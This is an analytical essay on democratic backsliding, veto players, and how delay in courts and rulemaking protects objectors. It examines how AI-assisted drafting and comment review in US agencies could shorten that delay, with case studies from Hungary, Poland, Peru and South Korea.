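Riedl, McCoy and colleagues studied 15 countries in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* and found three routes to executive aggrandizement. The most common was *legislative capture*, in which a disciplined party passes laws that remove the limits on its leader. Hungary, Poland, Turkey, India, Serbia and Moldova followed this route. A leader without a loyal legislature still has the other two options.

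The second route is *plebiscitary override*, in which a popular leader uses referendums to get around the legislature. When Venezuelans first elected Hugo Chávez president in 1998, his party and its allies had about a third of the seats in the legislature. Rafael Correa won Ecuador's presidency with no seats in its legislature. Both asked voters to approve an elected assembly to write a new constitution, won a large majority in that assembly and then let it take over the legislature's work. New elections under the new rules also gave each of them control of the ordinary legislature. Neither country's existing constitution provided for such an assembly, so each plan went ahead only because the country's supreme court allowed it.

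These cases weaken the argument for relying on vetoes in the legislature. Chávez and Correa faced legislatures they didn't control, which should have constrained them strongly, but they replaced the legislatures instead of bargaining with them. The courts could have blocked this at the start but chose not to. Opposition parties in both countries also failed to campaign against the first referendum.

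The third route is an *executive power grab*, in which the leader acts without legislators or voters. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, closed parliament in 2021 and then intervened in the courts. He ignored judges who ruled against him, and nobody enforced the rulings because the army supported him. Many Tunisians had also lost confidence in parliament and did not defend it. Bolsonaro's attempt in Brazil failed, partly because many politicians in his own party had won state and local offices in the 2022 election he refused to accept. Rejecting the result would have put their victories in doubt.

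Riedl and colleagues selected equal numbers of countries that had recovered, declined or become authoritarian, so their sample can't show how common each outcome is. Their cases do suggest that courts matter early, before a leader has replaced the judges, and that the opposition can win control of a captured legislature that still gets its authority from elections. Hungary's voters removed Orbán in April 2026, although Kukec and colleagues had written in 2025 that his changes made it nearly impossible to dislodge him.

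Power can also gather outside the executive. Riedl and colleagues identify a fourth route, elite collusion, in which politicians who take turns in power weaken democracy together without necessarily concentrating power in one leader. Peru is not among their cases, but its Congress has gathered power at the president's expense. The constitution lets a two-thirds majority remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", a term vague enough to cover almost anything. Congress used it against Martín Vizcarra in 2020, Pedro Castillo in 2022 and Dina Boluarte in 2025. Castillo had tried to dissolve Congress hours before the vote, so in his case removal also stopped a self-coup. Congress also elects the Constitutional Court, and in 2022 it replaced six of the seven judges. Peru's presidents faced a veto player with different aims, but this did little to stop one body from controlling the others,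 which is what Madison feared a legislature would do.

### When both parties agree

Vetoes can also stop working without anyone capturing the institutions that hold them. *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2024) describes periods of "frictionless government" in the United States, when large majorities of both parties, both chambers of Congress and the president all strongly support the same policy. This usually happens when the country faces an enemy abroad. In terms of veto player theory, everyone's ideal point has moved to the same side of the status quo, so the winset (the set of policies that can replace the status quo) is very large and vetoes no longer prevent change.

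The paper lists several protections that weaken together. Congressional committees hold fewer hearings, or use them to ask the president to do more. The opposition party has no reason to look for mistakes. Officials who doubt the policy have no allies in Congress, so they are less likely to speak up, and groupthink becomes more likely. Courts offer little help at first because cases take time and the law is on the president's side. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved the action, and courts have generally followed his reasoning.

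Their examples are the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, the Vietnam War, and the renditions and torture after the September 11 attacks. Each relied on a law Congress had passed by a very wide margin. Opposition grew later, and Congress often repealed the laws, but only after serious harm. Divided government would not necessarily have prevented this, since the two parties can agree about a foreign threat even when each controls a different branch.

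Deeks and Eichensehr accept that agreement can also produce good policy, and cite American support for Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion as a case that had not caused the usual harms when they wrote. Their cases show that a foreign threat can remove most of the obstacles to executive power at once. They looked mainly at failures, though, so we can't tell from their work how often such policies go wrong. They see signs of the same pattern in American policy on technological competition with China, where officials also argue that speed is essential.

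### Vetoes left behind by the previous government

If a leader fills the courts and the presidency with allies and then loses an election, those allies can remain in office and use their vetoes to protect what the leader did.

PiS lost power in Poland after the 2023 election, and the coalition that replaced it fell short of the three-fifths majority it needed to override a presidential veto. Duda stayed in office until August 2025, when Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS had also supported, succeeded him. Both vetoed bills from the new government. Duda had barely used the veto against PiS's changes to the courts, but under the same rules it became a major obstacle to reversing them.

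In Hungary's election on April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won two thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution, but Orbán's appointees still held the presidency and the Constitutional Court. In May, the law professor Drinóczi considered in *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* whether removing such officials could be legitimate. She draws on recent decisions of the European Union's courts, which treat the values in the EU's founding treaty, including democracy and the rule of law, as binding on members. She also uses a checklist from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, for judging whether a departure from normal legal protections is necessary and proportionate.

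She thought the case for removing an official depended on how far the official could block reform and how much they had done to entrench the old government. In her view, Constitutional Court judges met both conditions better than the president did. They could annul laws, and possibly constitutional amendments, and their rulings had helped the old government on matters such as electoral law. She wanted each judge's decisions and dissents assessed individually. She found it hard to justify removing President Tamás Sulyok, who had taken office only in 2024 and could delay laws or send them to the court but not stop them. She thought the case for removing a president might be stronger in Poland, where the president's veto can defeat the governing majority.

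Hungary's parliament went further and passed an amendment on July 13 to end Sulyok's term, by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz members boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Magyar argued that Sulyok had failed to stand in the way of Orbán's antidemocratic measures, and that voters had given Magyar a mandate to remove the president because he had campaigned on it. His supporters also feared that Sulyok would send the government's laws to a court full of Orbán's appointees.

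Sulyok signed the amendment five days later because he thought it followed the letter of the law, The Straits Times' *Hungary’s Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in office* (2026) reported. But he warned that removing officials this way "sets a negative precedent" and damages the separation of powers. The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which forced out the court's president, Péter Polt, an Orbán ally. On August 11 parliament elected András Baka, a former head of the supreme court, to replace Sulyok. Baka told lawmakers that "one party captured the state" under Orbán, according to The Irish Times' *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president* (2026).

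The argument for acting quickly is that a government which waits for captured officials to finish their terms may lose the next election before it can repair anything. Polish voters elected a new government in 2023, but much of its programme stalled. An official who holds a veto only because a previous leader weakened the rules also has a weak claim to the protection of those rules. Baka's own history supports the government's account, because Orbán's new constitution ended Baka's term at the supreme court early, after he criticised the Orbán government's changes to the courts.

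Yet the new majority used some of the same methods as Fidesz and PiS, which both changed judges' retirement ages to create vacancies. An age limit removes judges regardless of how they ruled, so it is very different from the individual assessment that Drinóczi recommended. Removing Sulyok was also less necessary once Polt had to retire, because Sulyok's main power was to refer laws to the court. And Sulyok did not block the amendment that ended his own term, although that was the obvious moment to try.

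The better case is for replacing the judges who can stop reform, with reasons given for each, and letting officials who can only delay it serve out their terms. Hungary's new government can argue that its reforms restore limits on power, and they may well do so. But after August its party held two thirds of parliament and had chosen the president, as Fidesz once had. Whether that is safer this time depends for now on the restraint of its leaders. The government had planned a wider constitutional reform for the autumn, and including rules that bind its own majority would be the best evidence that it means to give up some of this power.

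### What applies to governments that use AI

None of this research examines an executive that uses AI to draft, analyse and enforce on a large scale. Graham and colleagues' data on institutions end in 2010, and the case studies are about parties, courts and elections. Some findings should still hold, because they don't depend on how fast anyone works.

Veto points fail most clearly when the people who hold them agree with the leader. Poland's President Duda signed PiS's bills because he supported the party's programme, and quicker drafting would not have changed that. Slower procedures would not have helped much either, because PiS ran them and wanted the bills to pass. Preserving friction is therefore a poor defence against a leader who already controls the people who apply it. Friction may even help such a leader, as it helped PiS when the Constitutional Tribunal needed a larger majority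 to strike down laws.

The countries where vetoes worked give more reason to worry about speed. Romania's government took office after an election in December 2016, and the president's referrals to the Constitutional Court slowed its changes to the justice system. The delays left more of the programme unfinished when the coalition broke up in 2019, though they didn't defeat it themselves. A government that could prepare all its bills in the first few months, with replacements ready for any the court rejected, might have achieved much more before then, but that is only a guess about one country.

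Estimates of how much courts help are the ones most likely to change. The constraining index is based mainly on written rules. If ministries issued ten times as many decisions while the number of judges stayed the same, a country's score would not change, but its courts could review a much smaller share of what the government did. The halving of risk that Graham and colleagues found may therefore be too optimistic for such a country. But a court can sometimes stop thousands of decisions with one ruling against the rule behind them. This matters most when an automated system applies the same unlawful rule to everyone, because a single case can then show that all the decisions are unlawful.

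AI could also affect party unity, though there is no evidence yet of how much. Leaders keep parties together with jobs, money and threats, and software that tracked what every legislator said and who funded them would make disloyalty easier to punish. Legislators could use similar tools to find out privately how many colleagues would join a revolt. That might help more in a party like Johnson's, where many members were already unhappy, than in one where members fear being the first to object.

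AI would most clearly help the opposition by reading laws. Riedl and colleagues explain that legislative capture is hard to recognise because governments put harmful changes into long bills full of harmless ones. Fidesz increasingly relied on such bills. AI could find the harmful clauses within minutes, even in a thousand-page bill. Opposition members still could not vote the clauses down without a majority, but they could tell journalists, judges and voters about them before the law took effect, if the government left any time between publishing the bill and passing it.

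## What delay gives to those who would object

Opponents who find a harmful clause in a bill or regulation still need time to tell other people, organise and perhaps go to court. Delay gives them that time, and it gives everyone, including the government, time to learn whether the plan is a good one.

### Early warning for legislators

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, argued that American legislators use procedures to control agencies they don't have time to watch. The law makes an agency announce its plans, invite comments and consider them before it decides. The agency therefore can't quietly line up supporters and surprise Congress with a finished policy. Groups that stand to lose monitor the agency and complain to their representatives. Political scientists call this fire-alarm oversight, because legislators respond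 to complaints instead of routinely inspecting agencies themselves.

An early warning is more useful than a late one because either chamber of Congress can block a law that would reverse an agency's decision. Suppose the House wants a pollution limit of 50, the Senate wants 60, and both expect the agency to set it at 55. If the agency sets it at 60, Congress can't pass a law to move it to 55, because the Senate prefers 60. While the rule is still a proposal, though, the House can hold hearings or threaten to withhold the agency's funding.

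The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines the comment process during a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to help. This contradicts a further claim by McCubbins and his co-authors, that Congress designs procedures to favour the groups it wants to help. But it fits the fire alarm idea fairly well, since people who are about to lose something have the strongest reason to raise the alarm.

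### When a check can act in time

Suppose objectors need *n* days to notice a government act and *m* days to mobilise, a court needs *r* days to rule, and the act becomes irreversible after *c* days. A court challenge can work as a check only if *n* + *m* + *r* is less than *c*.

For example, a city plans to demolish an old market in 90 days. Residents need 10 days to find out and 40 to raise money and hire a lawyer, and a judge needs 30 days to rule, so the ruling comes on day 80, in time to stop the demolition. If the city finishes its paperwork faster and demolishes the market after 45 days, a ruling in the residents' favor comes five weeks too late.

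Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by a group of legal scholars, warns that courts could lose the chance to block unlawful acts beforehand if AI systems act quickly and in coordination across the executive branch. Injured citizens would have to seek remedies afterwards, which are harder to win against the federal government and may not repair the harm.

Delay matters more to objectors when an act is hard to undo. A court can order an agency to restore a regulation it repealed, but it can't restore a wetland that a developer filled in while the regulation was gone. Delay also helps objectors only if they know about the plan. They usually can't use months of private drafting unless someone inside the agency tells them about it, so faster drafting harms them less than it might seem.

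### What waiting is worth

Delay can also help a government that wants to make the right decision. Suppose an act has a 60 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 percent chance of a permanent loss of 100. Acting now is worth, on average, 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If the government waits until it knows which result it will get, it can act in the good case and do nothing in the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average, minus any loss from the delay, so waiting is better than acting now if that loss is less than 40. Economists call the gain from waiting its *option value*.

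The result depends heavily on the loss being permanent. If the government could reverse a bad act with a loss of only 10, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, and waiting would be better only if the delay caused a loss of less than 4. The result also depends on learning something during the delay. If there is only an even chance that the evidence will settle the matter, waiting is worth half of 60 plus half of 20, or 40, so the loss from delay must be less than 20. If nobody looks at the evidence, waiting brings only the loss from delay.

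AI could speed up what people learn during a delay as well as the paperwork. A government that can get the same analysis in a month instead of a year has a good argument for a shorter delay. But some information only arrives with time, such as how the first few towns fare under a new rule.

The calculation also assumes that the decision-maker cares about the loss. A leader who wants to close a hostile broadcaster may gain from the closure even if the country loses, and so have no reason to wait. The strongest reason to require delays by law is that the leaders who most need to wait are the least likely to do so voluntarily.

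### Which delays AI shortens in American rulemaking

American agencies make most of their regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and publishes a final rule. As Aida explains in *Ticking the Boxes*, the final notice must answer every significant comment. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after that notice is published. Major rules must wait 60 days, which gives Congress a chance to reject them.

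These legal delays are weaker than they look. The APA doesn't set the length of the comment period. An executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases, but a president can revoke it. The 30-day wait doesn't apply to a rule that relieves a restriction, as many repeals do. An agency can also move faster by using a *direct final rule*, which takes effect unless someone files a serious objection by a deadline, or an *interim final rule*, which takes effect at once, with comments afterwards.

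Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) found agencies repeatedly skipping the comment process. In one case, President Trump declared by executive order that loosening the limits on showerhead water flow needed no comment period. Presidents can avoid more of the process by declaring an emergency, as Trump did to impose tariffs.

The rest of the time rulemaking takes is incidental. People have to draft the proposal, read the comments and write the final rule, and AI can speed up all of this. The table uses invented numbers to show why this time matters to objectors even when an agency respects every legal delay. In the example, objectors need 10 days to notice the proposal and another 90 to hire lawyers, collect evidence and find someone the rule would harm. A judge needs 25 days to decide whether to pause the rule. Courts normally accept a suit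 only once a rule is final.

| Event | Staff read the comments | AI reads the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes the proposal | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Comment period ends | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Objectors are ready to sue | Day 100 | Day 100 |
| Agency publishes the final rule | Day 240 | Day 67 |
| Judge decides whether to pause it | Day 265 | Day 125 |
| Rule takes effect | Day 270 | Day 97 |

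When staff read the comments, the judge decides five days before the rule takes effect. When AI reads them, the judge decides 28 days after it takes effect. The public still gets 60 days to comment and a 30-day wait before the rule takes effect, but objectors lose 173 days that no law guaranteed them. They could make up some of that time by using AI themselves. If they could prepare in 40 days instead of 90, they could sue on the day the rule became final and have a decision on day 92.

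Slow courts usually help the agency, because a rule stays in force during a court challenge unless judges pause it. Some delays also favour the objectors who need them least. The long wait while an agency reads its comments protects objectors only by accident. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake* argues that the comment process has grown far beyond the text of the APA, drains agencies' resources and gives businesses and other well-funded groups an outsized role.

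### How agencies use AI on their rules

In mid-2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, proposed using an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them by January 2026. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks. One HUD employee said it had made several errors.

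Documents that became public in 2026, collected as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool (2026)*, describe a tool meant to compare each section of a regulation with the statute behind it, recommend what to delete and draft the rule to delete it. After the comment period, the tool would sort the comments into groups of arguments, and lawyers would choose which ones the final rule would address. DOGE estimated that this process would cut lawyers' work on each section from 30 hours to 1.2. Drafting the proposal and drafting the final rule would each take half an hour instead of 10 hours, and dealing with more than 100,000 comments would take 12 minutes instead of 10 hours.

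DOGE's sales pitch claimed that AI could cut the time needed to review 100,000 comments from ten hours to 12 minutes. The ten-hour starting point is hard to believe because it allows about a third of a second per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop, for *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, that the assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect", since even hurried reviews often took weeks. If so, AI could save more time than DOGE claimed, but only if 12 minutes, or less than a hundredth of a second per comment, is enough. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, doubt that a court would accept this as the consideration the law requires.

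In the instructions to HUD's staff, DOGE made deletion the default. An official who agreed with a deletion only had to select "agree", but one who wanted to keep the section had to write three or four sentences explaining why. Deleting a section the tool would have kept took about one sentence of explanation. This moved friction from the people changing the rules to the people objecting inside the agency, much as Poland's PiS did when it required a larger majority on the constitutional court to strike down laws. The tool also drafted both an ordinary proposal and a direct final rule each time, because the second document took almost no extra work. Officials could then recommend the direct final rule, which was quicker, though the instructions reserved it for changes unlikely to attract serious objections.

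It is unclear how many rules came out of this. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* mentions reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the tool to write all its deregulations. But the HUD documents don't show whether the department wrote or repealed anything because of it, and HUD's list of AI uses doesn't include it. Ascher and Lewis noted in February 2026 that the flood of rules DOGE expected had not reached the White House. Few agencies may have used the tool, or something other than drafting may have delayed most repeals.

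In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation intended to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce the draft. Complex rules can otherwise take years. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. One employee recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the legally binding text of the regulation.

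These errors date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so they are a poor guide to how well AI can draft rules now. Skerry (2026) argues in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, that checking an AI-written record would probably take longer than having experts write it. That objection also weakens as the drafts improve.

Agencies acknowledge more modest uses. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and sentiment. The Treasury has gone further, with a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities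 and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). No agency seems to have published measurements of how long a rule takes before and after adopting AI.

### When reviewers fall behind

If agencies write rules faster, reviewers receive more of them. Suppose reviewers can handle 12 rules a month and agencies start to send 30. The backlog grows by 18 rules a month and reaches 216 after a year, which is a year and a half of work.

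How much time AI saves depends on whether a rule has to wait for review. Significant federal rules go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, before the agency publishes them. If that office kept its usual checks, a rule drafted in 20 minutes would still wait 18 months, and AI would save almost no time. But the office works for the president, so an administration in a hurry would probably order shorter reviews.

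Courts and Congress can't hold new rules in a queue until they have time to review them, because a rule takes effect unless they stop it. If they have time to examine 12 rules a month and an agency issues 30, they must either let 18 take effect unexamined or give each rule 40 percent of the attention it would once have had. It would be better to examine the 12 most dangerous rules, but an agency that wanted to hide a harmful rule could publish it among 29 dull ones. One court ruling can stop thousands of automated decisions that rest on the same unlawful rule, but courts would have to review 30 unrelated rules separately.

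Zerzan told his colleagues "We're flooding the zone", which suggests that he valued volume for its own sake. He may only have meant that the department would be productive. Even then, its reviewers would have the same volume of work and fewer people to do it, because the department had lost more than 100 lawyers since Trump returned to office. Courts and legislatures could also handle more work if they get better tools.

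### Reasons that cost almost nothing to write

Judges rarely know a subject as well as the agency does, so they review the agency's reasons. They can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. The effort of writing a good explanation also used to restrain agencies to some extent. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, quotes the legal scholar Donald Kochan's view that the duty to respond to comments imposes "discipline on agencies".

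Aida describes how this discipline affects the person writing. An official who has to defend a rule in detail may discover that the defence is weak. A junior employee whose manager tells them to rebut a comment may develop doubts along the way and raise them. If the manager instead prompts an AI to reject every critical comment, it produces fluent rebuttals without anyone having to think about the criticism. Some critics of the process argue that officials become attached to a proposal early and may not sincerely consider comments even when they write the responses themselves. Aida thinks the evidence for this is unclear, but that AI could make the problem far worse if it exists. That effect of AI seems likely but remains untested.

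Comments also take less effort to write now. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, points out that a detailed comment used to be evidence that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying, neither of which an agency could see directly. Almost all of the 52 rule-writing offices surveyed by the US Government Accountability Office reported that comments had led to some substantive change. But a polished comment no longer shows much about its sender. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake, and that was before generative AI. More recently, according to Skerry, Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

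Broughel compares the result to George Akerlof's model of the used car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, so people with good cars stop selling. If agencies discount every comment because most are worthless, people with relevant knowledge have less reason to write, and agencies have a better excuse for ignoring them.

Broughel was answering Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University and had argued that AI could make bureaucracy easier for outsiders to understand. Broughel objected that this assumes the reasons an agency publishes are the ones it acted on. If officials decide for other reasons and their incentives stay the same, AI will give them better-looking justifications for decisions they would have made anyway. In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agreed that agencies might put on "scrutability theater"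 and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thought Congress, courts and the public could use powerful AI to examine agencies' decisions directly, which would give agencies a reason to use it honestly.

Caputo's reply works well for anything an outsider can check. AI can find in minutes that a cited study reached the opposite conclusion, or that the agency never answered the best objection. The reply works badly for motives, because if an official decides first and asks for reasons afterwards, and the reasons are accurate and consistent, no one can tell from reading that the decision came first.

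Even if an agency's reasons are good, it matters whether the agency found them before or after it decided. The evidence on many regulatory questions leaves room for several policies, and a skilled writer can defend any of them. When each defence took months, an agency with a weak case might drop the proposal, or cut corners and lose in court. If every proposal has a competent defence, judges learn less from the defence about which proposals to stop.

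Ascher and Lewis think the APA already offers a partial answer. Courts have long required agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods. By the same reasoning, an agency that relies on AI would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model and how it checked the results. A court could then see whether the agency asked the model for an analysis or a defence.

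That argument needs a challenger who knows that the agency used AI, and agencies don't say which rules they wrote with it. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) points out that AI text can go unnoticed, so people who may have a case don't know it. If they never find out, no delay is long enough to meet the timing condition. Skerry reports that an education group sued the US Education Department in October 2025 to find out how far it had used AI in rulemaking. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* suggests that members of the public take a cheaper route and submit comments asking whether the agency used AI, with what prompts and with what checks. The agency probably has to give a reasoned answer. This doesn't work for an interim final rule, which takes effect before anyone can ask.

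## How leaders get around friction

Vetoes, comment periods and court challenges slow a leader who uses the ordinary procedures. A leader can avoid many of these obstacles by acting unilaterally, for example by decree. The vetoes that remain can then help the leader, because opponents need broad agreement to undo the action.

### How vetoes can protect an order

The three parties that want defence spending at 35, 50 and 60 deadlock when it stands at 40. If the executive can set the figure alone and moves it to 58, the parties at 35 and 50 will want to lower it, but the party at 60 will veto any cut. The party at 35 would have vetoed a proposal to raise spending to 58, but once the executive has made the change, the party at 60 can keep it in place alone.

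Any figure from 35 to 60 is safe in this way. Without the party at 35, only figures from 50 to 60 would be safe, so the extra veto more than doubles the executive's safe range. If the executive chose 70, however, all three parties would prefer 60 and could pass a law to set it there, so an executive that wants 80 does best to choose 60.

Moe and Howell (1999) applied this reasoning to American presidents in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*. Suppose the member in the middle of Congress wants 40 and the president wants 80. Congress needs a two-thirds majority to override the president's veto. The member whose vote decides whether an override succeeds, called the *veto pivot*, wants 60.

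| Policy at the start | Result if the president can only veto bills | Result if the president can also act alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 70 | 50 | 60 |

If policy starts at 30, Congress moves it to 40 and the president signs, because the president prefers 40 to 30. A president who can act alone moves it to 60 instead. Congress would like to return to 40, but the president vetoes the bill and the veto pivot won't vote to override. If policy starts at 70, Congress can cut it to 50, because the veto pivot likes 50 as much as 70. A president who can act alone then raises it to 60.

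Moe and Howell think this model understates the president's advantage because it treats Congress as if it were one person. Members care more about their own districts than about the power of Congress, so they judge an order by what it does for their voters. A bill to reverse the order must get through committees and both chambers, and a single veto can then stop it. Moe and Howell report that Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes. The Constitution also describes the president's powers vaguely, which lets presidents claim authority in grey areas. But Moe and Howell expect presidents to choose these areas carefully, since an order that angers enough members or goes too far legally could be defeated.

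*Power without Persuasion* (Howell, 2003) developed the theory at book length and challenged the older view that a president's power lies mainly in persuading others to act. In this account, the president moves first and the other branches have to respond.

*Intra-Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action* (Foster 2019) asks why Congress lets the president act first when it could pass its own law. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) argues that deadlock can't be the explanation if members expect the order, because they would then compare a bill with that order instead of the old policy. Members may instead give up authority willingly to avoid attacks from voters or interest groups. If so, removing vetoes within Congress would do little to recover the lost power.

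### Whether deadlock leads to more orders

*The Elusive Search for Presidential Power* (Chiou and Rothenberg, 2014) estimated how significant each executive order from 1947 to 2002 was and compared three models that gave the president different amounts of discretion. The model in which presidents respond to the majority party in Congress fitted the record best. This suggests that presidents don't use orders mainly to get around a hostile Congress, because the majority's views would then have little effect on what they order. A large number of orders is therefore weak evidence of a powerful president, since many may do things the majority would have accepted anyway.

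Deadlock seems to lead presidents to act alone more often when Congress is weak. Bolton and Thrower's *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* covers 1905 to 2013. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had little capacity to check presidents, presidents issued more executive orders if the other party controlled it. After Congress built up its capacity, divided control made less difference. AI could recreate the earlier imbalance if it speeds up a president's staff while Congress stays as it is.

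Counting only executive orders can also mislead, because presidents have other ways to act alone. Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* describes two studies that seem to disagree. Jon Rogowski counted a wider range of tools and found that presidents use them often, especially when the other party controls Congress. Dino Christenson found that significant actions are rare, because Congress and the courts can turn the public against a president who goes too far. Both could be right if presidents take many small actions alone and few large ones. Christenson's explanation is hard to test, since nobody can count the orders a president chose not to issue.

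Voters could encourage unilateral action if they rewarded presidents for ending a deadlock. *Congressional Gridlock, Interbranch Conflict, and Public Evaluations of Direct Presidential Action* (Reeves and Rogowski, 2020) tested this in a survey of about 4,000 Americans in March 2018. Each person read about a president who had failed to get a bill on immigration, health care or sanctions through Congress. Half then read that the policy stayed the same, and the other half that the president had changed it alone.

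In a survey about an imaginary president with no party, people rated the president lower when the president acted without Congress. The drop was largest among people who disagreed with the policy, but it generally appeared among the policy's supporters too. It was also larger among people who expressed a stronger commitment to the rule of law. This suggests that deadlock doesn't by itself give a president public permission to bypass Congress. But other researchers have argued that Americans judge unilateral action mostly by party loyalty, so a real leader with devoted supporters might lose much less support.

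### Emergency powers

An emergency gives leaders a much stronger justification for acting alone than a stalled bill does. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) reports that nine out of ten modern constitutions specify who may declare an emergency and what extra powers the government then has. These powers can let the government act without the legislature's usual approval.

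In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In the second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), they raised the figure to 75 percent for the same number of countries and the same years. If a democracy had a 4 percent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, a 75 percent increase would make it 7 percent, so most emergencies would still pass without this kind of damage.

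The change between editions suggests that the size of the effect depends on how researchers estimate it. Its cause is also uncertain. Emergency powers may let leaders weaken courts and rivals, but leaders who already intend to do this may be more likely to declare emergencies. The war or terrorist attack that prompted the declaration could also damage democracy on its own. The first edition compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare democracies that faced similar crises but differed in whether they declared an emergency.

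Case studies give some support to the idea that emergencies speed up a democratic decline already under way. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. In Turkey, Erdoğan's government had been tightening its control over courts and the media before the failed coup of 2016. It then governed under a state of emergency until 2018, dismissed large numbers of officials and judges, and replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study describes a much longer use of emergency powers in Hungary, where Orbán's government kept one emergency or another in force from 2015 and often used the powers for matters unrelated to the crisis that had justified them.

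Democracy had declined in all five countries, so the comparison can't show how often emergencies lead to decline. Dagan and Benvenisty accept that many democracies have come through emergencies safely and that leaders can dismantle a democracy without declaring one. Turkey is still fairly good evidence that an emergency can contribute to a decline, because the government made its largest changes while the emergency restricted opposition and public debate.

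Bjørnskov and his co-authors found that emergency declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries where a second chamber must approve them. Of the 853 declarations in their data, 115, about one in seven, were unlawful. One explanation is that leaders who expect a refusal don't ask. Another is that every extra requirement gives a government one more rule to break, so the same behaviour counts as unlawful in one country and lawful in another. The finding therefore doesn't show that second chambers make leaders behave worse, but it does show that a veto over emergencies is not enough unless other people can act when leaders ignore it.

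### South Korea's six hours of martial law

In 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, was deadlocked with the opposition-controlled National Assembly, the country's only legislative chamber. The opposition had rejected his budget and moved to impeach several officials, while he had vetoed three bills to investigate his wife. NY1's *South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol removed from office* (2025) describes his declaration of martial law as an attempt to break the deadlock.

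| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 December, 22:17 | Yoon tells his cabinet about the plan in a meeting of about five minutes, and most ministers object |
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 22:28 | Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, orders the arrest of leading politicians |
| 4 December, 00:12 | Soldiers try to enter the Assembly through a back door |
| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and get into the building |
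| 00:48 | Members of the Assembly open an emergency session |
| 00:50 | Yoon and Kim order commanders to break into the chamber and drag the members out |
| 01:02 | All 190 members present vote to lift martial law |
| 01:11 | Soldiers begin to withdraw |
| 04:26 | Yoon announces that he accepts the vote |
| 04:30 | The cabinet ends martial law |

The Assembly voted two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration, and 12 minutes after the order to remove its members. It could act this fast because the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly, 151 of its 300 members, demands it, without a second chamber, a court ruling or the president's signature. If the constitution had required two thirds, the 190 members in the building would have been ten votes short.

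The Assembly members also needed the soldiers to move slowly. Troops on their way to an election commission building questioned their orders and stopped at rest areas, and some ate noodles at a convenience store. The head of the national police testified that he had ignored a request to track the politicians on the arrest list. The Israel Democracy Institute also credits the crowds who gathered quickly and the Assembly's staff. If police or soldiers had kept away 40 of the 190 members who voted, the vote would have failed.

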